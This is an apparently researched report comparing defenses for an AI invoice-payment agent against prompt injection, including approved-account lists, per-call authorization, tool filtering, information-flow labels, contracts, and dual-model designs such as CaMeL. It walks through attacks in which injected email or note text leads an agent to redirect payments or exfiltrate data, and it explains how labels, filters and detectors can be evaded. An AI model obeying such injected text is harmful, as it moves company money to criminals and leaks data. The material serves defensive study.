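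| Email from known senders only | First invoices from new vendors | Email from a known vendor's hijacked mailbox | Narrows it |
| No payment tool | Employees queue every payment | A false bank account on a vendor's record, which an employee then pays | Breaks it |
| Payment to listed accounts only | Payments to new vendors and new accounts, until a person lists them | A false or inflated bill paid to a listed account | Narrows it |
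| A person approves every payment | About 33 hours a month for 1,000 invoices | A fraudulent payment that the person approves | Slows it |

### Limits on email

An agent that can't receive outside email can't receive invoices, so an employee has to read each one and type in the vendor, the amount and the purchase order number. A stranger would then have to fool the employee instead of the model, but the company would still be doing much of the work it wanted to hand over.

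David C recommends a rule that has nearly the same effect: a model processing information from someone should have only that person's privileges. The rule came out of an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. Nobody would give a random outsider access to privileged tools, so a model that reads outsiders' email shouldn't have them either. This barely limits a mail summarizer. But even an honest vendor has no right to move the company's money, so an invoice agent would lose its payment tool as soon as it opened an invoice. David C accepts that some uses will fail such a test, and writes that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

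Accepting email only from a list of known senders disrupts the workflow less, because established vendors' invoices still reach the agent and a clerk handles the others. The list keeps out a stranger who knows only the department's address, but not a criminal who has taken over a known vendor's mailbox. That criminal can read the vendor's correspondence and may learn which orders are open and for how much. A request to change the vendor's bank details would then come from the right address and refer to a real order.

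### Limits on payment

Without a payment tool, the agent can still read invoices, match them to purchase orders and prepare entries for a clerk, much as Microsoft's Payables Agent does. This is useful, but the agent can't make the payments. Removing the tool also leaves the money exposed if the agent can still change the bank details that clerks use for payments.

Letting the agent pay only accounts on an approved list preserves much more of the work. Employees maintain the list, and the payment software rejects any other account, so the agent can't send money to a stranger's account even if an email convinces it to try. A company with stable suppliers mostly pays accounts it has paid before, so the agent can handle most invoices alone. New vendors and changed bank details wait for an employee, who can call the vendor on a number from the company's own records.

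This works only if a person, not the agent, changes the accounts on file. Otherwise the software might only compare a payment with an account number that came from the same email.

Payment on an invoice forged in a real vendor's name would then go to the real vendor rather than the forger, though the company may have trouble getting the money back. A dishonest vendor could still overcharge. Software can reduce that loss by rejecting any amount above the open purchase order and any second payment for the same order, but it can't verify that the goods arrived.

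### Why ordinary permissions miss the attack

Suppose a criminal diverts the payment for the $12,000 order. The agent reads the email, looks up the vendor, replaces the bank account and queues a $12,000 payment to the new account. The company has authorized the agent to do all four things, and the amount matches a real order. A permission system that checks only whether the agent may use each tool will allow every step.

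Six national cyber security agencies describe a similar failure in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). In their scenario, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to its email, contracts and financial systems, and checks the agent's permissions only at deployment. An attacker who compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow can then change contracts and approve payments. The audit logs look legitimate because a trusted agent took every action. The agencies advise organizations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which seems to exclude letting an agent pay invoices unattended.

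*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of problem a cumulative authorization failure. In its example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. Injected text in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file and propose sending it to the auditor. The agent is allowed to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file's name is ordinary. Only the file's history shows that sending it would break the user's instruction. A payment to "the account on file" can look just as harmless to anyone who doesn't know that the agent changed the account a minute earlier.

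*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, published in June 2026, examines whether common software for building agents would catch such a payment. Mellafe Zuvic inspected the public code of three projects: LangChain (with its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to Stripe's payment services. The paper distinguishes a capability gate, which determines what tools an agent has, from per-call authorization, which determines whether the agent may make a particular call with particular values. A capability gate can determine whether the invoice agent can queue payments at all, but deciding whether it can queue $12,000 to this account takes per-call authorization.

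All three projects had capability gates, but none had per-call authorization by default. LangChain and LlamaIndex check that the requested tool exists and can check that its inputs have the right form, but a criminal's account number can pass that check. Stripe's toolkit lets a developer restrict the agent to certain actions, then passes on the amount and customer the model supplies. These findings cover only the defaults. They exclude any checks Stripe makes on its own servers, because Mellafe Zuvic could inspect only public code.

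Mellafe Zuvic also built ScopeGate, a per-call check that uses no language model. It refuses a call unless the tool is on a list, restricted inputs such as the account have approved values, and the amount is under a ceiling. Calls with outside effects may also need a key that guards against repeats. ScopeGate refused the payout request that LangChain had carried out. It also refused 48 prepared unauthorized calls and all 29 made by a model that could revise its attempts after each refusal, and it allowed all 10 legitimate calls.

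These are small tests by the tool's own developer, and ten legitimate calls are too few to show how often ScopeGate would delay genuine invoices. An earlier version also had a bug that let through a payment whose amount wasn't a valid number. But the design relies on approved values that come from outside the model and stay fixed during the conversation, rather than on recognizing an attack. For the same reason, the invoice agent must not edit its own list of accounts.

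### Giving the agent only the tools it needs

Permissions can also change with the task. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, tested a simple version of this on their benchmark of 97 office, travel and banking tasks and 629 security cases. Before seeing any outside text, the model chose the tools it needed for the user's request and lost access to the rest. An agent asked to summarize email, for example, could read mail but not send it.

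Without a defense, one of the benchmark's attacks succeeded against GPT-4o in nearly half of the cases. With the tool filter, the strongest attack succeeded in 7.5% of cases. Both the model and the attacks are now old, so this rate is weak evidence about current agents, but the filter's weaknesses still apply.

In 17% of AgentDojo's security cases, the tools needed for the user's task were also enough to carry out the attack. One of the benchmark's banking tasks asks the agent to pay a bill described in a file, and one of the attacker's goals is to send as much money as possible to the attacker's account. Both require a tool that sends money, so removing that tool to stop the attack would also stop the agent from paying the bill. The share would be much higher in a department that pays bills, because many of AgentDojo's tasks only require reading.

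Debenedetti and colleagues identify two other problems. An agent may not know which tools it needs until it has read something, and an attacker may have influenced the choice by then. If the agent keeps one context across several tasks, text injected during an earlier task can still be there when a later task needs a payment tool.

A tool filter has to allow a tool for every purpose or block it altogether. Progent, the system that Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, developed, also restricts a tool's inputs. It can let an agent send chat messages to one person and nobody else. It works as follows:

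1. A language model reads the user's request and writes rules for the tools and inputs the task needs. It has not yet seen any outside text.
2. Ordinary software checks every tool call against the rules and blocks any call they don't allow.
3. As the agent learns more, the model can propose new rules. Another program compares them with the old ones.
4. Changes that only remove permissions take effect automatically. Changes that add permissions need approval, which a person or a preset policy can give.

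On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% when every added permission was approved automatically, and the agent still completed about as many of its ordinary tasks. The rate fell to zero when a careful person reviewed the initial rules and each added permission. Only 6% of proposed changes added permissions, so the reviewer had far fewer decisions to make than someone approving every action.

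These results depend on sensible rules. Shi and colleagues assumed that their careful reviewer would never allow the money-sending tool without restricting the recipient. If the initial rules let the invoice agent pay any account, a fraudulent payment would need no new permission, so nobody would review it. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, a 2026 paper that compares several such defenses, also says that Progent's guarantees depend on the quality of its rules, and that people make mistakes when they write rules by hand.

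Shi and colleagues also left out two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent toward a different but legitimate hotel. They reasoned that an attacker who controls the information can falsify it, and that even a person couldn't tell it was false. Excluding them was fair for their study, but a forged invoice is the same kind of false information. On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, Progent let through 3.9% of the attacks, mostly because the attacker's tools had names and descriptions similar to those of legitimate tools.

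Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, criticize Progent and similar systems for concentrating on single tool calls and simple injections. Ji and colleagues define privilege escalation as any action beyond the minimum needed for the user's request, including using a permitted tool with the wrong inputs. By that definition, diverting the $12,000 was privilege escalation even though the agent was allowed to make every call. But they acknowledge that the minimum is often unknown in advance. When a clerk types "process the new invoices", nobody can list the right payments before reading the invoices. In their benchmark tests, no attack succeeded against their own system, which enforces rules based on labels.

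### A person approves every payment

A person who compares each payment with the purchase order, and calls the vendor about any new account, can stop a fraud that fooled the model, whether the email contained an injection or only a lie. The criminal has to deceive a person as well as a model, and the person can use evidence that the criminal didn't write.

If each check takes two minutes, checking 1,000 invoices a month takes about 33 hours, or roughly four working days. That may be reasonable when a single payment can be $12,000. McKerchar warns that approval adds delay and requires someone to be available, but an invoice due in 30 days can usually wait a few hours.

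It is less certain that the person will still be paying attention at the 900th invoice. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people see so many requests that they stop looking closely at what they approve. Most of the evidence comes from programming, where an agent may ask for permission many times an hour.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so this rate alone doesn't show whether users would catch a dangerous one. Anthropic therefore had an outside company run an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers refused it. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

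Anthropic published these figures to support its decision to replace most prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also had none of their own work at risk, and a clerk responsible for company money might be more careful. Anthropic's usage data offer some support for this, since users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests. Willison accepts that constant confirmation doesn't keep people safe, but notes that the automated check still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

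People without a programming background also approve things they shouldn't. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 such people supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who reviewed every action let through about 40% of those seven. Participants who had first set general rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information let through about 60%. They had mostly chosen "ask me" as the rule, then said yes when the agent asked. A list of approved accounts avoids this because the software refuses every other account without asking.

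Better prompts help people judge proposed actions. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 actions each, half of them unsafe, using one of four kinds of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
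| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The further gain from stating the combined effect could be due to chance. Even with the best prompt, people approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe actions, and they refused more of the safe ones. In an accounts department, that would mean more honest vendors waiting for their money. The rates could be different there, because far fewer than half of requests are fraudulent and a clerk can check a purchase order.

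For the invoice agent, a useful prompt would show that the vendor's account had changed, when, and which email led to the change. The company's own systems should supply these facts, because an email that misled the agent could also have influenced the agent's summary.

The company can also ask for fewer approvals. McKerchar suggests approving safe, frequent actions automatically and reserving human review for rare, irreversible ones. With a fixed list of accounts, the agent could pay listed vendors up to the amount of an open purchase order, and an employee would handle new vendors, changed accounts and invoices that don't match. If 30 of the 1,000 invoices needed a 15-minute check, the work would take seven and a half hours a month instead of 33. The employee would have time to call each vendor, but would need to take the phone number from the company's records, not the invoice.

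## Can one context be safe if the system tracks untrusted text?

A list of approved accounts restricts every payment in the same way, whatever the agent has read. Software could instead track where the text in the context came from and restrict the agent's tools only after untrusted text has entered. Security researchers have worked on this approach, called information-flow control, since the 1970s. Each piece of data carries a label that records how much to trust it and who may see it. Anything derived from the data inherits the label, and software outside the model checks the labels before it runs a tool call.

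The agent could then read email and make payments in one context without a person or the software having to recognize an attack. The software checks only whether outside text was in the context when the model requested a payment.

The check has to run outside the model, because an attacker who can write to the context can also influence any check the model makes there. Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with private data in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*. Their attacks obtained 43.8% to 75.6% of the protected items when the defense relied on the model to notice requests for private information. When separate software checked every tool call that could share data, leakage was 0% to 3.3% in all their tests.

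### Labels and how they combine

*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) defines a label as a pair (R, t), where R is the set of people who may read the data and t is a level of trust, such as "suspicious" or the higher level "trusted". When text labeled (R′, t′) enters a context labeled (R, t), the context's label becomes (R ∩ R′, min(t, t′)).

When a context contains two texts, only people allowed to see both may see what the model writes next, because it could reveal either one. The context is only as trusted as its least trusted text, because a single suspicious text could influence everything the model writes from then on.

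Suppose the invoice agent is processing the vendor's $12,000 invoice, and the only possible readers are the clerk, the financial controller and the vendor.

| What enters the context | Its label | The context's label afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's instructions and the clerk's request | Clerk, controller, vendor; trusted | Clerk, controller, vendor; trusted |
| The vendor's email | Clerk, controller, vendor; suspicious | Clerk, controller, vendor; suspicious |
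| The company's record of the vendor | Clerk, controller; trusted | Clerk, controller; suspicious |

The company has set the payment tool to require a trusted context. When the model requests the payment, the software blocks it because the context is labeled suspicious. It would block payment of a genuine invoice as well as a forged one, because the label shows only where the text came from.

If the agent could also reply to vendors, a second rule could require every recipient of a message to be in the context's set of readers. The vendor drops out of that set when the company's record enters the context, so the software would block any later reply to the vendor. That would protect the company's internal information, but it would also stop the agent from confirming that the invoice arrived.

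Some tools read and send data in a single call. One of Kravchenko and colleagues' test tasks has a tool that fetches a confidential legal packet and emails it. The context is still clean before the call, so a check at that point would allow the call. Their software instead checks the label the context would have after the call.

### A payment blocked for good

Reading more text can't unblock the payment. If the context is suspicious and text with trust r enters, the new level is min(suspicious, r), which is suspicious whatever r is. More generally, if a context with label (R, t) takes in n texts with labels (A₁, r₁) to (Aₙ, rₙ), its label becomes (R ∩ A₁ ∩ … ∩ Aₙ, min(t, r₁, …, rₙ)). New text can remove readers or lower the trust level, but it can't add readers or raise the trust level.

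Kravchenko and colleagues prove from this that further reading can never clear a block caused by low trust or a missing reader. Even if the agent looked up the purchase order, the delivery record and the bank account on file, all of them trusted, and found that everything matched the invoice, the software would still block the payment.

The agent loses its payment tool when it opens an invoice, as it would under David C's rule that a model gets only the sender's privileges. The workflow breaks again, this time automatically and partway through the job.

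In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) measured the damage to task completion using the AgentDojo benchmark with GPT-4o. The table shows the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed when nobody was attacking it. The last column is for FIDES, their own system, which tries to recover some of that loss.

| Type of task | No label checks | One label for the whole context | FIDES |
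|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Workplace chat | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Email, calendar and files | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |

The single label did not hurt results on the travel tasks, because the policy let many travel tools run in an untrusted context as long as no private data leaked. A company can't be so lenient with a tool that moves money, so the banking row is the better guide for an accounts department.

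### Hiding the email from the planning model

FIDES tries to keep the context trusted by keeping untrusted text out of it. For an email, it works roughly as follows.

1. The planning model, which chooses the tools, requests the email. The software stores any part that would lower the context's label and gives the model only a name for it, such as "body of email 1".
2. The model can use that name in a later tool call. The software fills in the real text when it runs the call, so the model never sees it.
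3. If the model needs a fact from the hidden text, it can put a question to a quarantined model, which reads untrusted content but has no tools. The software hides the answer behind another name.
4. Before running a call that could do harm, the software checks the label of the context in which the model chose it and, depending on the policy, the labels of the values it contains.

Hiding the email protects the money only if the policy in the last step also requires the payee to have a trusted label. If the software checked only how the model chose the tool, the agent could pay a hidden account number that came from a stranger. Costa and colleagues give the example of a messaging tool whose recipient must be trusted, while the message may include text from the web.

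When an agent handles an invoice, it learns from the email which vendor to look up. FIDES gives a tool's result the combined label of everything that went into the call, so even the company's own vendor record comes back untrusted, because a stranger chose which record the agent would see. A strict rule for payees would then block the legitimate payment again.

Costa and colleagues' design partly addresses this by limiting how much a hidden text can convey. Their labels can also record the type of a value, such as yes or no, one choice from a fixed list, or free text. If a company has 40 open purchase orders and the quarantined model may only pick one of them, its answer carries at most log₂ 40 bits, or about 5.3. That is too little to hold an instruction or a new bank account number, so a developer might let the payment tool accept that answer. A stranger could still influence which order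 the agent pays. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their tests because most AgentDojo tasks did not need it.

In those tests, attackers succeeded 152 times against an agent with no label checks and never against FIDES. AgentDojo's scoring recorded three successes against FIDES, but the researchers inspected them and concluded that none was a real breach. The cases they discounted this way included actions the policy allowed and attacks that only changed the wording of a text. An attack can therefore make the agent produce a false summary without being counted as a success.

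The researchers also labeled a field untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. This made sense as a baseline, but it meant that no attack could come through a field they had wrongly trusted. The result shows that the checks work when the labels are right, but a company would have to label its data without knowing the attacks in advance.

The attacks are also old. Kravchenko and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Luna, a newer model, followed none of AgentDojo's injections in 160 episodes without a defense, so a perfect score on this benchmark is now weak evidence that a defense works.

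On average, FIDES completed about eight percentage points more tasks than the agent with a single label. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, the advantage was 16 points. FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks with o1 but 41% with GPT-4o, partly because GPT-4o often confused the names of hidden values or made unnecessary calls.

A better model can't recover all the lost banking work. In 43.8% of the banking tasks, the right actions depend on the content of the data, so the model has to see some of it before deciding what to do. Many of these tasks involve reading a file and following its instructions, and Costa and colleagues consider it correct to block them.

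In one banking task, the user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent unexpectedly judged the transactions by their amounts and dates, which were trusted, and never opened the descriptions, which a stranger could have written. The context stayed trusted, so the software allowed the change. An invoice agent could sometimes avoid untrusted text in the same way if the company's own records held all the facts it needed.

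### Four ways out of a block

APPA starts from the stranded payment and looks for what could let the agent continue. When the software refuses a call, it tells the agent which approved routes remain. In Kravchenko and colleagues' model there are only four besides reading more:

- **A required event takes place.** A rule may demand, for instance, that someone log a legal clearance before a contract goes out. Logging it satisfies that rule but does nothing about low trust.
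- **An authority approves the call.** The authority can be a person, a fixed rule or another model. The approval covers one exact call and leaves the context's label as it was, so the next payment needs a new approval.
- **Approved software transforms or labels the data.** A program might remove personal details from a file, or assign a label to data that arrived without one.
- **A temporary branch does the reading.** The branch is a separate context, and the main one never receives the untrusted text.

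The branch helps only if the agent uses it before the email enters the main context. After that, according to the theorem, an action blocked for low trust can go ahead only after an approval, a transformation or a new label. But in the proof, transformations and new labels can't raise the trust of a context. They help when software cleans the data before it enters the context, or when the trust level was unknown. So in practice, an invoice agent that has already read a suspicious email would need an approval.

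If a person has to approve every payment, the company again spends 33 hours a month on checking. A fixed rule, such as the approved list combined with purchase order limits, could handle routine invoices. But that rule would protect the money without labels, so the labels would add little for those payments.

With a branch, an invoice could go through as follows.

1. Before opening the mailbox, the agent starts a branch and fixes the form of its answer: a purchase order number, an amount, and yes or no to whether the invoice shows the account on file.
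2. The branch begins with a copy of the main conversation and the same label. It reads the email and becomes suspicious, so the software stops it from paying anyone or changing bank details.
3. The branch fills in the form. The software checks that every value has the right type and range, and rejects free text.
4. The software passes the form to the main context and discards the branch's conversation.

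A stranger who controls the branch can still make it return false values that fit the required form. Kravchenko and colleagues acknowledge this and leave the developer to decide whether the main context may treat the answer as trusted. If not, the answer stays untrusted and the payment remains blocked. It is reasonable to trust a purchase order number if the payment software takes the payee and the maximum amount from the company's records, but it would be a mistake to trust a bank account number, even though that also has a fixed form.

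### How APPA performed

Kravchenko and colleagues ran 6,600 test episodes with the models GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash. They used 24 tasks from AgentThreatBench, an existing benchmark, and 20 office tasks from Bench-Corp, which they wrote themselves. One office task is a wire transfer that needs outside approval. Some episodes tested unprotected agents or rival defenses. APPA protected the agent in 1,320 episodes, and no attack succeeded in any of those.

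In half the episodes, the researchers told the model to follow instructions it found in the data. This is a useful test because the software is supposed to stop attacks even when the model has been fooled. Under these conditions, AgentThreatBench attacks succeeded against unprotected agents 40.0% to 69.2% of the time.

On Bench-Corp, the protected agents completed 87% to 91% of their tasks, depending on the model, which was almost as many as without protection. On AgentThreatBench they completed 64.2% to 76.7%, while the ordinary unprotected agent completed 83% or more. Part of that gap comes from three tasks whose scoring required an exact phrase that APPA's fixed-form answers lacked.

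Much of the agent's completed work depended on having ways to continue after a refusal. With Luna on Bench-Corp, the agent completed 88% of its tasks with the full system, 56.5% without branches, and 35% when the software did not offer it a way past a refusal. No attack succeeded in any of these versions.

The researchers repeated the same 44 tasks many times, so the 1,320 episodes were not independent. If they had been, finding no successful attacks would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.23% (at 95% confidence). Also, nobody revised the attacks to get around APPA's rules.

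The comparison with FIDES is even weaker. Attacks on Bench-Corp succeeded against two FIDES configurations in 26% to 35% of episodes, but the researchers had set up both without several rules the tasks required, such as limits on the exact recipient. They also designed Bench-Corp to exercise APPA's features. Kravchenko's contact address is at archestra.ai, which suggests a commercial interest in the results.

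### Checking each value in a call

*APEX* (2026) describes a defense that lets the agent read outside text and act in the same context, without tracking labels through the model. Before the agent reads anything from outside, a second model turns the user's request into a fixed contract that lists the permitted actions and where each value in them may come from. When the agent proposes an action, the defense traces every value back to its permitted source and refuses the action if any value doesn't match. Ordinary software does most of this checking, but a model decides which piece of evidence fits when several could.

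The main example is a banking task from AgentDojo in which the user asks the agent to read a notice from the landlord and adjust the rent payment. The notice announces an increase of €100, but an attacker has added text to redirect the payment to another account.

1. The contract allows one change to the scheduled rent payment. The new amount must be the old amount plus the increase in the notice. The payee and the other details must come from the existing payment in the bank's records.
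2. The agent reads the notice, falls for the attack and proposes a payment of €1,200 to the attacker's account.
3. The defense finds €1,100 in the existing payment and €100 in the notice. The sum matches, so it accepts the amount.
4. The proposed payee doesn't match the one in the bank's records, so the defense refuses the change.
5. The defense puts the original payee back, checks the proposal again and lets it through. The landlord gets the higher rent and the attacker gets nothing.

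A single label for the whole context would have blocked this payment once the agent read the notice. Under the contract, the untrusted notice can supply only one number. For the invoice agent, a contract could require the payee to come from the vendor's record and the amount from the purchase order. "Process the new invoices" would not authorize a change of bank details, so the defense would block the change even if the email led the model to request it.

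The contract does not guarantee that the €100 figure is correct. If a forger had written the whole notice and asked for €500 more, the defense would have accepted the figure because it came from the permitted source. *APEX* excludes such cases from its guarantee because the user authorized the agent to rely on the notice. The extra money would go to the real landlord, as it would with a list of approved accounts.

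The defense also replaces some values in outside text with unique codes that serve as decoys. If a code appears in a proposed action, the agent has used a value that the contract did not allow there. On MCPTox, a benchmark of misleading tool descriptions, attacks succeeded in 6.45% of cases without the decoys and in none with them.

On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded against the unprotected agent in 17.0% of cases and never against the protected one. The protected agent completed 86.6% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 88.7% without protection. All attacks also failed on four other benchmarks. On the sixth, one of 180 attacks succeeded. It slanted a report on economic data in favor of one country. The user had asked for a report, and the contract did not require it to be fair.

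The researchers also tried attacks adapted to the defense, and none succeeded. But each attack got at most five rounds of revision, far fewer than GPT-Red had in training. The tests also left out AgentDojo, where the adaptive method had added little to the original attacks, so no adapted attack was tried on the rent payment.

The contract sometimes interferes with legitimate work. In 74 of AgentDojo's 629 attack cases, the agent failed to finish the user's task and the defense had blocked a legitimate action. A contract fixed in advance also can't fully express a request such as "do the tasks in this email", because the user has left the choice of actions to the sender.

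### Wrong labels and lost labels

All these systems depend on someone describing the company's data and tools correctly. An email's address lines suggest who may read it, but someone may have forwarded it to others. If the company labels all mail from known vendors as trusted, the system will still treat the context as trusted after the agent reads an email from a hijacked vendor mailbox, and will leave the payment tool available.

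Costa and colleagues mention that a system might relabel a document as trusted after a filter finds no injection in it, but they warn that relying on such filters can weaken the guarantee. If an attacker fooled the filter, the attacker's text would be labeled trusted, and adaptive attackers have beaten most of the filters that researchers have tested.

Labels can also disappear when the agent saves data. Suppose a company lets its agent change a vendor's bank details based on an email, and the email comes from a stranger. FIDES's rules would give the changed record the email's label, so a later lookup would return it as untrusted. But many accounting systems have nowhere to store a label. In its next session, the agent would then read the stranger's account number as trusted company data, and a contract that takes the payee from the vendor's record would approve the payment.

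*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) lists this kind of delay as one way untrusted text can reach an action. In one of its test cases, an agent stores a document in memory and uses it in a report three days later. By then the first session has ended, and the labels from that session are gone unless the software saved them with the document.

### Influence without copying

Text can also affect an agent's actions without being copied into them word for word. The model may reword the text, or the text may change which tool the model calls without appearing in the call. Searching a payment request for phrases from an email would miss both effects.

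Cai and colleagues built 400 test scenarios using 20 agent frameworks. In half of them, untrusted text reached or influenced a sensitive action. A detector modeled on FIDES flagged 108 of those 200 scenarios and 106 of the other 200, little better than chance. It flagged 17 of the 40 scenarios in which the text changed the agent's decision without appearing in the action.

These results don't show that FIDES would let the same attacks through. The detector checked mainly for known paths between tools, while FIDES treats any untrusted text that has entered the planning model's context as something that could influence every later call. FIDES therefore doesn't need to detect the influence, but it blocks a lot of harmless work. A system that tried to allow that work by identifying which texts had actually influenced a call would face the problem that Cai and colleagues studied.

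Their own detector, NeuroTaint, does much better. When it detects possible hidden influence, it replaces the untrusted text with something neutral and has a model judge whether the agent would still have taken the action. It missed 13 of the 200 scenarios with influence and wrongly flagged 16 of those without. A miss rate of 6.5% is too high to protect payments from a sender who can try again, and NeuroTaint only examines logs after the agent has finished. It could still help a company find out whether an email had led to a wrongful payment.

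FIDES has a smaller gap of its own, because its proof covers data passed directly into a tool call but not what an observer could learn from the agent's choice of tools. If the agent contacts a vendor only when a confidential record shows a dispute, the contact itself reveals the dispute. Costa and colleagues accepted this gap because closing it would mean blocking almost every outgoing action after the agent had read anything confidential.

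The repairs that preserve the most work don't rely on a single context alone. FIDES sends hidden text to a quarantined model, and APPA opens a branch to read it, so in both systems the context that holds the email can't make payments. *APEX* comes closest to a single context, since the same agent reads the notice and proposes the payment, but its protection comes from a contract written before the notice arrived. When a decoy reveals an attack, *APEX* discards the agent's context and gives any remaining work to a new agent that has not read the attacker's text.

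## What is gained and lost by separating reading from paying?

FIDES and APPA send an email to a separate context when reading it in the main one would block the payment. A company can instead separate reading from paying from the start, giving strangers' emails to a model with no tools and the tools to a model that never sees the emails. A stranger then can't put instructions in front of the model that pays. But that model can't see the invoice either, so someone has to decide in advance which facts from the invoice it may receive.

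### An invoice passes through two models

Willison (2023) proposed this design in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. The privileged model takes requests from the user and can use tools, while the quarantined model reads untrusted content and has no tools. An ordinary software controller runs the tools and determines what each model sees. Willison assumed that an email could take over the quarantined model at any moment, so the protection can't depend on how that model behaves.

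The $12,000 invoice could go through as follows.

1. The clerk asks the agent to process the new invoices. The privileged model requests the new mail.
2. The controller fetches the vendor's email and stores it under the name "email 1". The privileged model receives only the name.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and fills in a form with the purchase order number, the amount and the bank account.
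4. The controller checks the form. The order number must belong to an open order, the amount must be a number, and the account must have the right number of digits. It also compares the account with the one on file, and gives the privileged model the order number, the amount, and a yes or no.
5. The privileged model looks up the vendor, finds an open order for $12,000, and queues a payment of that amount to the account on file.

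Suppose the email also contains an injection meant to change the vendor's bank details. The quarantined model may follow it, but has no tool for changing anything. Like a branch in APPA, it can at most fill in the form falsely, for instance with a different open order or a higher amount.

### Free text reopens the channel

Willison allowed the quarantined model's output to reach the privileged model only if software could verify it, for example by checking that it was one category from a fixed list. But invoices don't always fit a form, as when a vendor writes that part of the delivery is late or that a credit from last month applies. If the company adds a field for remarks, an injection can make the quarantined model copy an instruction into it. The privileged model, which has the payment tool, then reads the instruction much as if it had opened the email itself.

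The controller can limit the length of a remark, but it can't reliably tell a remark from an instruction. Willison proposed replacing such text with a name, so that the privileged model can have "remark 1" shown to the clerk without reading it. The clerk can then act on the late delivery, but the agent can't, and a persuasive remark might still fool the clerk.

ConductorOne's *Splitting AI Agents to Contain Prompt Injection* describes a commercial system of this kind that handles employees' requests for software access. Its quarantined agents usually turn an employee's stated reason into a choice from a fixed list, but sometimes pass on a summary. Willison's rule would forbid these summaries because they are free text. ConductorOne gives no test results showing that summarizing removes injected instructions.

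Willison himself called the pattern "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and one programming mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model can undo the protection.

### CaMeL turns the request into a program

Hiding text behind names also leaves a gap that Willison had missed, because an attacker can still influence what text a name stands for. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed this out in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), which Willison discusses in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025). In the paper's example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. An attacker who can write in the notes makes the quarantined model return a different address. The privileged model sees only a name for the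 address, so it sends the document to the attacker. An invoice agent would have the same problem if its privileged model could request a payment to "the account in email 1".

Their system, CaMeL, keeps the two models but has the privileged one write a complete program before anyone opens the email. The program is in a restricted form of the Python programming language. For the invoice it might look like this, in simplified form:

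```
email  = read_email()
name   = ask_quarantined("Which vendor sent this?", email)
amount = ask_quarantined("What is the total?", email)
vendor = look_up_vendor(name)
if amount == vendor.open_order.amount:
    queue_payment(vendor.account, amount)
```

CaMeL runs the program in these steps.

1. The privileged model writes the plan from the clerk's request and the tool descriptions alone.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan line by line and makes the tool calls.
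3. When the plan asks the quarantined model a question, the interpreter stores the answer as a value that the privileged model never sees.
4. The interpreter tags each value with its source and permitted readers, and the tags carry over to derived values as FIDES's labels do. (The "Ca" in CaMeL stands for "capabilities", which here means these tags.)
5. Before each tool call, a policy examines the tool, the inputs and their tags, then allows or denies the call. The system can also ask the user to approve a call that the policy would otherwise deny.

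A policy could require the account in every payment to come from the company's vendor records. If a badly written plan took the account from the email instead, the interpreter would refuse the payment.

The company has to write policies that also let honest invoices through. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a rule that neither the recipient nor the amount of a payment may come from an untrusted source. That rule would block the plan above, because the amount comes from the email. The plan could pay the amount on the purchase order instead, but a stricter policy might still reject the vendor's record because the email supplied the name, as in FIDES.

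Another advantage of writing a plan as code is that software can examine it before it runs. Nikolaou and colleagues built a checker that follows every path through a CaMeL plan and tests rules about the order of steps. An accounts department could use such a rule to reject any plan that queues a payment before looking up the vendor. In a test on a plan for responding to security alerts, the checker caught all seven unsafe variants, while a simplified version of CaMeL's own policies caught one. The researchers chose rules that go beyond what CaMeL's policies can express, so the gap shows what the checker adds but not how often real plans are unsafe.

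### How much work CaMeL loses

The survey *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark while completing a comparable share of tasks. Later reruns by other researchers also found that it stops the attacks, but with a much larger drop in completed tasks.

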